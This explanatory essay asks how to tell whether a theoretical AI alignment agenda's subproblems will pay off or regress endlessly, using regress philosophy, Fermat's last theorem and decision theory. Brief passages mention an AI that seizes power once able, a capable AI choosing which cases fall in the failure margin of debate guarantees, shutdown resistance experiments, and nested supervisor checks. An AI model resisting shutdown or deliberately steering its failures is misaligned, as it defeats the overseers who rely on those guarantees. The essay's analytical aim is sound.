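# How to tell whether a theoretical alignment agenda's subproblems will pay off or multiply without end

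## Subproblems that pay off and subproblems that never end

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), gives a common but broader definition, in which an AI's goals, values and behaviour should all match its makers' intentions. It notes that scientists still largely don't know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice much of the field works on behaviour alone. Much of this work is experimental, with researchers training a model, testing it, and adjusting the training. Some of it is theoretical, such as proving results about idealised agents, looking for exact definitions of words like "honesty" and "agency", and designing training schemes on paper.

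Theoretical work often replaces one hard problem with several smaller ones, then replaces those with more. Sometimes this eventually produces results, but sometimes each answer only raises more questions and the original problem is no closer to being solved. People deciding whether to join, fund or leave such a project would like to know early which is happening.

### Why some of the research is theoretical

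The AI systems of most concern don't exist yet. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) gives this as the reason for using game theory to ask how long capable AI agents and people would take to coordinate. Without generally capable systems to study, Nayebi argues, theory has to establish when guarantees hold, "and what they even are". The Singapore survey judged in July 2026 that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, and described assessing that risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

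Building the systems wouldn't remove the difficulty, because some of the tests that matter are too dangerous to run. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, and you test him first by making him mock dictator of your town. If he behaves well, you learn little, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away. An AI that has no real chance of seizing power differs in the same way from one that has the chance and knows it. Any inference from the safe case to the dangerous one depends on an untested theory of how minds change between the two. Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

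Researchers disagree about how much the safe tests leave out. According to the Singapore survey, experiments on component abilities, such as copying oneself to other machines or resisting shutdown, have made the risk more concrete. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes a middle position in its May 2025 research agenda. It thinks evidence from current models may be too weak and complete formal proof may be too hard, so it wants limited mathematical guarantees alongside experiments. Anyone who thinks tests on present systems miss something important can see a use for theory, even without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's bleak view.

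### Breaking a problem down

A couple has to be at a wedding on Saturday, and their car won't start. They suspect a flat battery, so the problem of starting the car becomes the problem of charging the battery. They don't own a charger, so they have to find one. Their neighbour has one and lends it to them.

A *research agenda* has the same structure on a larger scale. It consists of a stated goal and the problems its authors think they must solve to reach it. A *subproblem* is a problem people work on because solving it should help solve a larger one, its *parent*. Charging the battery is a subproblem whose parent is starting the car. A *reduction* is the claim that solving certain subproblems, either all of them or any one, would solve the parent. Researchers may have proved a reduction, argued for it, or only hoped that it holds. The couple's reduction is closer to a hope, since the starter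 motor may be at fault instead. The chain of subproblems should end at a *stopping point*, which is something that someone has already solved, that people can check, or that they accept without further argument. The couple reach theirs when the charger comes over the fence.

Now suppose the neighbour wants his ladder back first, but a cousin has it and won't return it until she gets her drill back. By Friday night the couple have completed several errands and the car is still dead. This is a *subproblem regress*, a chain in which work on each subproblem keeps producing new ones and the original goal comes no closer.

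UK AISI deliberately breaks problems down. Its team writes out the argument a developer would need to show that an AI system is safe, then tries to turn the gaps in that argument into well-defined problems for specialists who aren't currently working on alignment. The team began with debate, a training scheme in which an AI plays a debating game that honest and accurate answers should win. Researchers found a flaw in earlier versions, called the obfuscated arguments problem, that makes honesty intractably harder than deception in some games. The team is working on a revised protocol intended to fix this.

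If the revision works, learning theory would usually guarantee success in a proportion 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small positive number. This creates a new problem, because a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to choose which cases fall into the ε. Every step in this chain is sensible, but the steps alone don't show whether it will end in a solution or keep producing new subproblems.

A chain can also yield something useful along the way. A *payoff* is either a result that is useful to people who don't share the agenda's goal or assumptions, or a step that provably brings the goal closer. One reader of UK AISI's agenda replied that he didn't expect debate to work out, but that its subproblems would be broadly useful anyway. If he is right, the agenda will pay off even though it misses its goal.

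### Harmless and vicious regresses

Philosophers have argued about endless chains since Plato, and one of their distinctions helps here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last one, in which each member leads to or generates the next. The natural numbers are an example, since every number has a successor, and hardly anyone is troubled by this.

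Other endless series wreck the theory that produces them. John Passmore showed the difference by comparing similar claims in *The Infinite Regress*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Reasoning* (1961). "Every event has a cause" generates an endless series of causes, but this is harmless, because an investigator can find the cause of a fire without knowing what caused that cause. The cause matters in a different way if, to know an event has happened, one must know how it came about. The investigator then can't know that there was a fire without knowing its cause, can't know that the cause occurred without knowing what caused it, and so on. Since she would have to complete an endless series first, she can never know anything.

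A regress is vicious when each step needs the next one finished first. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Anne, who borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If everyone in the chain is a borrower, the sugar has no source. Someone, however far back, must have lent their own.

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of dependence is the only thing that makes a regress vicious. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several reasons, and that in some cases the verdict depends on weighing a theory's advantages against its drawbacks. His example is the Earth resting on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on. The story contains no contradiction, but each turtle makes it more extravagant. Maurin (2007), in *Infinite Regress*, holds that dependence is the one interesting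 sense of "vicious". When a theory contradicts itself, for instance, she thinks the problem is the contradiction and the regress is only a sign of it.

Someone judging research can use both views. When subproblems depend on one another, solving them may yield nothing useful until the last one is solved. Nolan's turtles illustrate that even a series of subproblems that does end can take more work than the goal is worth.

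Whether a regress is vicious also depends on what question it is meant to answer. Ricki Bliss, whose argument the Encyclopedia describes, points out that an endless chain can explain each of its members by the next one and still not explain why there are any members at all. Each borrower can say where her bag of sugar came from, so the regress fails only if someone wanted to know where the sugar came from in the first place. This is why an agenda's stated goal matters so much when judging its chain of subproblems.

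Regress arguments about explanations extend easily to research, and Wieland more or less extends them in *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas* by restating them in terms of problems and solutions. In such a regress, the proposed solution to a problem works only if someone first solves another, similar problem. Applying the same solution to that problem requires solving yet another one first, so the original problem never gets solved this way. His example is the Roman poet Juvenal's question about guarding an untrustworthy wife: who will guard the guards if they can't be trusted either?

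The same regress can arise in alignment. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of open problems for theorists, many approaches to training safe AI rely on people or weaker AI systems to supervise more capable ones. If checking that the supervisor is trustworthy were as hard as checking the system it supervises, Juvenal's objection would apply in full. The chain can end, however, if each supervisor is weaker and easier to check than the system it supervises, and a competent person checks the last one. Whether the regress continues therefore depends almost entirely on whether the two problems are "similar," as Wieland's premise requires.

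In ordinary science, new subproblems are often harmless. A theorem in number theory usually raises new questions, but it stays true whether or not anyone answers them. By contrast, a result of the form "this training method is safe, provided that someone solves X" may be excellent work, and may tell people exactly what to do next, but it doesn't show that the method is safe until someone solves X.

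The analogy is imperfect in a way that favours the researchers. A philosopher can often show from the wording of a theory that its regress has no end. A critic of a research agenda has typically only seen three or four subproblems lead to others, so her claim that the chain will never end is a forecast, and the next subproblem may turn out to be easy.

### Why the two look alike from inside

David Armstrong compared someone stuck in a regress to a man who presses down a bulge in a carpet only to see it come up elsewhere. Wieland (2011), in *Filling a Typical Gap in a Regress Argument*, points out that whether the man succeeds depends on his task. If it was to get rid of that particular bulge, he succeeds every time. He fails if it was to get rid of every bulge, or to get rid of the first one without shifting the problem elsewhere. Wieland adds that the shifting is sure to go on forever only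 if the man must treat every bulge in the same way; otherwise he could cut the carpet or buy a smaller one.

Researchers in a subproblem regress may be in this man's position, and they needn't be fooling themselves. Their paper correctly reports that the bulge is gone. An agenda that will pay off produces the same sort of papers, so counting papers doesn't help much in telling the two apart. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a page from a survey of technical AI safety research, lists nine theoretical agendas with between four and ten papers each. The list is useful for finding something to read, but an agenda with ten papers may be no closer to its goal than one with four.

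New concepts are hardly a better sign. UK AISI hopes that theorists will find ideas that make AI security far more tractable, as entropy did for information theory. A concept like that could make an agenda succeed, but a new name for the old difficulty can feel much the same in its first year. Passmore advised looking hard at the start, because "it is the first step in the regress that counts". If the original trouble recurs in the same form in the first proposed answer, adding more steps won't cure it. This is good advice for research too, though there the trouble may return in a form that nobody recognises for some time.

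A growing list of open problems can be a sign of progress, but a regress would lengthen the list too. UK AISI's team wrote in 2025 that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists, and presented this as an improvement on a few years earlier. It probably was, because turning a vague worry into a precise question is real work. The team also says that most of the questions don't depend on progress with the others, as one would hope in a harmless series. But it warns that when people can't tell which problems are most critical, they drift towards those that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable. A group that does this will solve many problems and sincerely feel that things are going well.

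In most fields, real-world results eventually correct such a feeling, but here the correction is weak. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned. Research therefore has to aim at proxies, and people can succeed on a proxy while still being wrong about whether the AI is aligned.

### Two ways to be wrong

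A person judging an agenda can err by quitting a slow one that would eventually produce results, or by funding one that never will.

Funders can quit an agenda too early or stay too long, and both errors are hard to notice afterwards. If they quit too early, nobody can identify the results that further work would have produced. An agenda funded for too long still reports true results each year, so the loss is whatever else the money and the people could have done. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises this second concern, calling for scrutiny of the assumptions behind alignment research and of the opportunity costs of particular technical approaches.

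Funding for alignment research is no longer trivial. The Alignment Project, a fund backed by UK AISI and other governments, companies and philanthropists, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

Reducing the risk of dropping an agenda too early tends to raise the risk of continuing one too long, and vice versa. A rule to drop any agenda whose list of problems has grown for two years would save money, but it would also end agendas whose researchers were still working out what their problem was. A rule to wait for results would never end any agenda. A better rule has to use something other than the amount of work or the mood of the people doing it.

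Five histories offer evidence about how to tell the two kinds of subproblem apart. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, raises the question of how outsiders could tell that anyone had solved a subproblem. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which raises the question of where their chains of proof end. Researchers on eliciting latent knowledge want an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer, and their work allows us to compare each subproblem's difficulty with that of the one before. Hilbert's programme, an attempt in the 1920s to prove that all of mathematics was free of contradiction, raises the question of whether the goal was reachable at all. Agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of what agents and their goals are, has run long enough to count the problems it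 has opened and closed.

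## Writing out the subproblems and checking that they add up

Papers from a research agenda usually describe its subproblems one or two at a time. To see whether they add up to the goal, a reader has to draw them all as a single tree, with the goal as the root at the top and an arrow from each subproblem up to its parent.

Computer scientists have drawn trees like this for more than fifty years. In *A Survey of the Literature on Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (1970) sorted the field's methods into three groups, including problem reduction. A problem-reduction program replaces a problem with simpler ones until it reaches some it can solve directly. To integrate a sum, for example, it can integrate each term separately, but it then needs all of the answers. If one term is difficult, it can try substitution or integration by parts, and only one of them has to work.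 Programmers use a diagram called an AND/OR graph to show which subproblems must all be solved and which are alternatives.

### Marking the branches and the arrows

Subproblems are *all-of* if researchers must solve every one to solve the parent problem, and *any-of* if solving one is enough. The couple with the dead car could get to their wedding by starting the car or by phoning a taxi, so these are any-of. To start the car, they need both a charger and a few hours to run it, so these are all-of.

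Authors often don't say whether their agenda needs every subproblem solved or just one of them. This makes negative results hard to interpret, since a proof that one subproblem is unsolvable defeats the agenda if all of them are needed, but only removes an option if any one would do. It also means authors can call a subproblem essential when they apply for funding, then call it one option among several after someone shows it can't be solved.

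The arrows need labels too. When a program splits up an integral, the rules of calculus guarantee that the pieces add up to the answer. Research agendas seldom have such a guarantee, so it helps to give each arrow one of three labels. "Proved" means that someone has proved that solving the subproblems would solve the parent. "Argued for" means that someone has written out reasons that a critic could attack. "Hoped" means that the authors think the subproblem is relevant but haven't argued for it. Solving a subproblem, however well, doesn't improve the label on the arrow above it.

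### Some arithmetic

The probabilities here are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but they show how much the shape of a tree matters.

Suppose an agenda has three all-of subproblems with chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If they are independent, meaning that solving one doesn't change the chances of solving the others, the chance of solving all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another agenda has two independent any-of routes with chances of 0.3 and 0.2. It fails only if both routes fail, which has a chance of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so its chance of success is 0.44. That is about twice the first agenda's chance, even though each route is less likely to succeed than any of the three subproblems.

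Both figures assume that the arrows hold. If the reduction is only 50% likely to hold, they fall by half, to 0.105 and 0.22. The second figure treats the two any-of routes as sharing one doubtful assumption. If each route has its own separate 50% arrow, the chance that at least one works rises slightly to 0.235. In a longer chain of five arrows, each 80% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 0.33, even if someone solves everything at the bottom.

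This makes the reduction worth checking early. In the all-of example, proving it would double the agenda's chances, as much as solving the hardest subproblem completely would. Disproving it would save everyone the work on all three subproblems.

Subproblems in the same agenda are rarely independent. Suppose the three all-of subproblems are all much easier if neural networks have a simple internal structure, and there is an even chance that they do. If the structure is simple, the chances of solving the subproblems are 0.8, 0.9 and 1; otherwise they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each subproblem still has its original chance on average, but the chance of solving all three rises from 0.21 to about 0.37. The strongest possible correlation would raise it to 0.5, the chance of solving the least likely one. Correlation can also be negative, for instance when two subproblems need the time of the only person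 able to solve either, and then the chance of solving them all falls.

When only one of several routes has to work, positive correlation between them lowers the chance that any will. Suppose two routes depend on the same unproved lemma, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, the routes work with chances of 0.6 and 0.4. Their overall chances are still 0.3 and 0.2, but the chance that at least one works is 0.38, compared with 0.44 if they were independent. If the weaker route works only when the stronger one does, it adds nothing, and the chance is 0.3. Someone who defends an agenda by pointing to its backup routes should therefore be able to say what those routes don't have in common.

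### How Fermat's last theorem became a problem about curves

The equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has many solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 2, such as 3² + 4² = 5². According to Fermat's last theorem, it has none for any larger whole number n. Pierre de Fermat wrote in a margin around 1637 that he had a proof, but nobody has ever found it. According to *who is andrew wiles*, a page on the science writer Simon Singh's website, the mathematician David Hilbert declined to look for a proof because he would have needed three years of study first, and he didn't have that much time "to squander on a probable failure".

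The first branching in the tree is all-of, and its reduction is easy to prove. A solution with exponent 15 would also give a solution with exponent 3, because a¹⁵ is the cube of a⁵. Every n above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime, so it is enough to rule out solutions for those exponents. Mathematicians settled 3 and 4 long ago, which left the primes from 5 upwards.

The approach that eventually worked uses elliptic curves, which are smooth curves with equations such as y² + y = x³ − x². The key conjecture was that all elliptic curves with rational coefficients are "modular". Ribet's *Galois representations and modular forms* illustrates the idea with this curve. For a prime p, mathematicians count the pairs (x, y) that satisfy the equation when only remainders after division by p matter, add one point "at infinity", and subtract the total from p + 1. For p = 2, all four possible pairs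 satisfy the equation, so the total is five and the result is 3 − 5 = −2. The result is −1 for p = 3 and 1 for p = 5.

Multiplying out the infinite product X(1 − X)²(1 − X¹¹)²(1 − X²)²(1 − X²²)² and so on gives −2, −1 and 1 again as the coefficients of X², X³ and X⁵, and the match continues for every prime except 11. The product defines a modular form, a highly symmetric type of function. A curve is modular if some modular form matches it in this way for all but finitely many primes. Yutaka Taniyama raised the question in 1955, and Goro Shimura stated the conjecture in its present form in the early 1960s.

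Yves Hellegouarch began connecting Fermat's equation with elliptic curves in the late 1960s. According to Rubin and Silverberg's *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, he used results about Fermat's equation to prove results about elliptic curves. Proving Fermat's last theorem through this connection would require the reverse, using results about curves to prove something about the equation.

In 1985, Gerhard Frey proposed that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow if all elliptic curves were modular. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ had a solution for some prime n above 3, it would give the curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ). This curve would be very strange because its discriminant, a number computed from the coefficients, would be a perfect nth power apart from some factors of 2. Frey reasoned that such a curve couldn't be modular. If he was right and all elliptic curves are modular, the curve can't exist, and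 neither can the solution. But his argument was heuristic, so he hadn't proved that modularity implies Fermat's Last Theorem.

In August of that year, Jean-Pierre Serre wrote a letter stating two precise conjectures about modular forms. He pointed out that, together with the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, they would imply Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians at first expected the two new conjectures to be easy and nicknamed them "epsilon", the usual symbol for a small quantity. Serre had replaced a doubtful arrow with a proved one by adding another all-of subproblem. The total doubt may have been about the same, but part of it now lay in a precise statement that someone could try to prove.

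Epsilon was subtle, but Ribet proved what was needed in the summer of 1986. Each modular form has a level, which is a positive integer. Ribet showed that if Frey's curve were modular, a form of level 2 would have to match it, at least in the remainders after division by n. No suitable form of level 2 exists, so the curve isn't modular. The proof also shrank the remaining subproblem. Frey's curve is "semistable", which limits how badly it can degenerate when one looks only at remainders, so it was enough to show that semistable curves are modular.

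Once Ribet had proved the reduction, a proof of the semistable case by any method would also prove Fermat's last theorem. The semistable case was still hard. According to the citation for Andrew Wiles's 2016 Abel Prize, mathematicians widely thought the modularity conjecture "completely inaccessible" at the time. There were other routes, but a broader conjecture of Serre's, which implied both modularity and Fermat, also looked intractable.

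Ribet had removed the risk of solving the subproblem and finding that it didn't settle Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) writes that he began work in the late summer of 1986, as soon as he learned of Ribet's result. He later told the American television programme NOVA that the news had "electrified" him. It also helped that modularity was a major conjecture in its own right, so partial progress would matter to people who didn't care about Fermat.

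### The gap in the 1993 proof

Wiles split the semistable case again. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had already proved a theorem implying that, for curves meeting a certain condition, some modular form matches the curve in the remainders after division by 3. Wiles set out to extend the match to 9, 27 and all higher powers of 3, which is enough to prove the curve modular. For most of the curves that failed the condition, he found an argument using 5 instead of 3, and the few left over were already known to be modular.

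He announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. Questions from colleagues checking the manuscript then led him to a flaw in one calculation, an upper bound on the size of an object called the Selmer group. Rubin and Silverberg's report went to press that December with the gap still open. Slightly simplified, the tree then looked like this:

- **Fermat's last theorem** (all-of, reduction proved)
  - Exponents 3 and 4: solved
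  - Prime exponents from 5 upwards (reduction to the line below proved by Ribet)
    - Every semistable elliptic curve is modular (all-of, reduction proved)
      - A match in the remainders after division by 3: solved by Langlands and Tunnell
      - Extending the match to higher powers: open, waiting for one upper bound

With the tree in this state, Rubin and Silverberg could say exactly which results the gap affected. The missing bound left Fermat's last theorem unproved, but it didn't affect Wiles's proof that infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves are modular. Nobody had proved that before, so the work would have produced a new theorem even if the gap could never be filled.

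The repair was an any-of problem, so one working argument would be enough. Wiles and Richard Taylor tried to mend the faulty construction, then tried an argument using 2 in place of 3, but both attempts had stalled by the end of August 1994. On 19 September, while looking one last time at why the original construction failed, Wiles saw how to complete an approach he had abandoned in 1991. This approach gave the bound without the faulty construction, so the reductions above it did not have to change. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) sets out the top of the finished tree in two lines: Ribet's theorem that modularity of semistable curves implies Fermat, and Wiles's theorem that semistable curves are modular.

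*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote out a proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems in Lean, a language that let a computer check every step. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the state of the project. A shared graph solved this problem by linking each statement to the smaller ones below it, so that any agent could look up the unproved pieces that were ready to work on.

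Someone still had to check that the cases in the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem added up. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that the main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier formal proof covers the smaller ones, so all the cases are covered. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) found that some intermediate results are narrower than the published theorems and apply only to Frey's curves. They are still sufficient, because a subproblem only has to be as general as its parent requires.

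### Arrows that mean "should help"

Alignment agendas rarely have an arrow as good as Ribet's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that an arrow in its 2024 diagram of its own research means that solving one problem "should help" solve another. An agenda with such arrows may still be worth pursuing, since Frey's arrow was no better in 1985. But within months Serre had written down what was missing, and within about a year Ribet had proved it. It is therefore useful to ask of any "should help" arrow what further statement, if true, would prove that solving the first problem helps solve the second. If researchers still can't state it after several years, they may solve the subproblem and find that it doesn't help with the parent problem.

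The comparison with Fermat is a little unfair because his theorem is a mathematical statement, whereas "this AI system will behave as its makers intend" is a claim about the world, which a proof alone can't establish (formal verification has the same limitation). Near the root, a careful argument that solving the subproblems would solve the parent may be the best available. Lower down, where both parent and subproblem are mathematical, researchers can reasonably aim for a proof. Fermat is also a famous case because the subproblem was eventually solved. Even with a proof that solving a subproblem would solve its parent, people can spend their careers failing to solve it.

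### Signs of a bad tree

Some problems on an agenda's list have no arrow leading up from them. Researchers may be working on these because they find them interesting, and in mathematics that can be a good enough reason. Wiles told NOVA that a good mathematical problem is defined by "the mathematics it generates". But a funder who is paying for the goal at the root also needs a reason to think that solving the problem would help reach that goal.

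A root that nobody defends is harder to spot, because every paper mentions it in the introduction. Asking the researchers to argue for the whole chain exposes it. Each can explain why their own problem matters for the next one up, but assumes that a colleague, who may be assuming the same thing, has worked out the rest.

The most useful check is to assume that every problem at the bottom of the tree has been solved, then try to write out the argument that this solves the root. Sometimes no such argument exists. For example, an agenda might split the problem of finding a training method that is both safe and affordable into finding a safe method and finding an affordable one. Two teams could solve these with two different methods and leave the parent problem unsolved. The ε problem in UK AISI's debate work is a subtler case. The guarantee could hold as stated and still not make the AI safe,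 so preventing the AI from choosing when to fail belongs on the tree as an all-of subproblem, next to the guarantee.

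## Setting a test for success: the case of decision theory

Once the tree is drawn, we need a way to tell when a problem on it is solved. This was easy for Fermat's last theorem. Wiles's colleagues could find the gap in his proof whether or not they liked his approach, and he agreed that it was a gap.

A *success test* lets people outside the project tell whether a subproblem has been solved, even if they don't share the researchers' hunches. Researchers should write the test before they start, because one written afterwards tends to fit whatever they found.

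Decision theory shows what can happen without a test for success. Alignment researchers took it up largely through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, as part of a wider agenda on what agents are. An AI is a program, so it may have to deal with copies of itself, or with others who predict its choices by reading its code. The standard theories disagree about such situations. Philosophers have general arguments for their theories, but in this dispute they have mostly tested them by asking whether each theory's advice seems right in particular cases.

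### Newcomb's problem

The most famous case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already left. Should the agent take both boxes, or only box B?

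| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) judges an act by what the agent should expect if she learned that she had done it. If she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so she should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, box B is only 1% likely to be full, so she should expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and it would do so for any predictor with accuracy above 50.05%.

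*Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. The agent can't change what is in box B, so her probability p that it is full is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so CDT recommends it, and agents who follow CDT usually leave with $1,000.

Both calculations are correct, so more arithmetic won't settle the disagreement. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

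Neal (2026) tries to settle Newcomb's problem, after what he counts as 57 years without a consensus, by describing versions that someone could build. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, his predictors use ordinary statistical patterns among the participants, and he argues that taking both boxes is then clearly right. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and he thinks even CDT then recommends taking one box, because the participant can't tell whether she is the simulation. This makes the problem much more concrete, but Neal still hopes that readers will find the answer obvious once they see the details.

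### Each repair met a new case

EDT does badly in another case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. An agent gains the equivalent of $1,000 by smoking and $1,000,000 by not dying of cancer. CDT recommends smoking, but EDT recommends abstaining because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining wouldn't prevent cancer.

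Anyone who wants to take one box and also smoke needs a theory that treats the two cases differently. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an argument that the cases do differ. If a follower of CDT could bind herself in advance, she would commit to taking one box before the predictor looked at her, because this would cause the predictor to fill box B. She wouldn't commit to giving up smoking, because this wouldn't change whether she has the lesion.

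Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, which he wrote up in 2010, uses this difference. The agent chooses as if she were determining the output of the computation she is running. Unlike a lesion, a good predictor has in effect run the same computation.

Vladimir Nesov had already posed a harder case, called counterfactual mugging, in 2009. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

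If Alice shows her low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents every time, which is better. But once she is holding a low card, showing it would save her 25 cents, and timeless decision theory lets her take the card into account and show it.

Under Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), also from 2009, she should follow the plan that looked best before she saw the card. This works well in the game, but it requires her to have foreseen every situation she might face. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a realistic agent may be unable to do that.

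Yudkowsky and Soares combined these ideas into *functional decision theory* (FDT). An agent that follows FDT asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. It treats itself and a good predictor like two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which must give the same answer to the same sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended the theory in a leading philosophy journal, partly through new counterexamples to CDT and EDT.

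FDT's supporters propose to test it by how much utility its followers achieve. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that one can invent a dilemma to reward any rule, even choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They therefore claim success only in "fair" problems, roughly those where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides. They didn't have an exact definition of fairness, so the test had an unsolved subproblem of its own.

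### What the algorithm would have done

FDT also has to explain what it means for a decision function to have given a different output. If the function outputs "one box", then "it outputs two boxes" is false in the same way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, but the agent still has to work out what would happen if it were true. Researchers call these suppositions *logical counterfactuals*.

The five-and-ten problem shows how badly a program can go wrong when it chooses by proving what would follow from each action. The program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the code of its simple world, in which it receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes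 the 10.

Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time, this program takes the 5. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The program eventually finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the program gets $5. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.
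3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program's own proof system can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S. The proof therefore exists, and the program finds it.

The obvious repairs don't fully solve the problem. The program could search the shortest proofs first and act on the first one that compares the two bills. That works here, but if the world's code is harder to predict, the shortest proof may also be misleading. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own choice doesn't guarantee sensible expectations either. An agent that always goes left might believe that only a cosmic ray hitting its circuits could make it go right, and so expect disaster if it does.

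It could also try each option at random now and then, but this only teaches it what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, a security guard who steals once at random might get away with it, but an interviewer who could read her code would never hire her if her policy was to steal.

The five-and-ten problem provides half of a success test. A proposed theory fails if it takes the $5, but taking the $10 is much weaker evidence that the theory works, since a programmer could simply write "take the 10". Nobody has supplied an agreed account of which answers a theory of logical counterfactuals should give in general.

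### Two critics and the replies

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal, and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one example, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know that nothing like this will happen to you again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz calls this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed. But he admits that neither side can prove its judgement right "from neutral premises".

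He argues that counting utility doesn't help much, because the answer depends on when one starts counting. People who pay do better among those already facing the blackmailer, but people known to refuse may do better over a whole lifetime because they face fewer blackmailers. FDT's defenders think the lifetime comparison is the one that matters.

Schwarz also has an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about particular cases. In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If the function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" implies both that box B is empty and that it is full. FDT gives no advice until someone explains how to avoid this.

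In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill describes a case in which you must take one of two open boxes. The box on the right costs $100 to take. The box on the left is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will certainly burn you to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the box on the right. FDT recommends taking the box on the left. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the option with the best outcome to people who are certain of the outcomes, and FDT doesn't.

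Abram Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that one should judge the plan by the probabilities before the prediction is made. Planning to go right always costs $100, while planning to go left costs nothing but carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning, so going left is the better plan unless burning is as bad as losing $10²⁶. The arithmetic is correct, but it only persuades people who already think that a plan's being good in advance can justify walking into a visible bomb.

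They did make progress on a smaller point. MacAskill objected that under this standard you should eat the avocado sandwich you once expected to prefer, even after finding that you like hummus better. Demski answered that a plan can depend on what you learn. "Eat whichever you turn out to like" is the best plan even by the old probabilities. This seems to answer the objection.

MacAskill also pointed out that a predictor needn't run your algorithm. She might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the most natural reading, FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. If so, the two theories may well give the same answer in Neal's realistic versions, where the predictor uses such statistical patterns. Demski's general defence was that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term, that UDT is more exact, and that other theories run into similar trouble when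 an agent can prove things about its own actions.

A June 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, repeats two complaints Schwarz had made eight years earlier, that the theory is too vague to give real recommendations and that the ones it supposedly gives are absurd.

### Choosing a yardstick first

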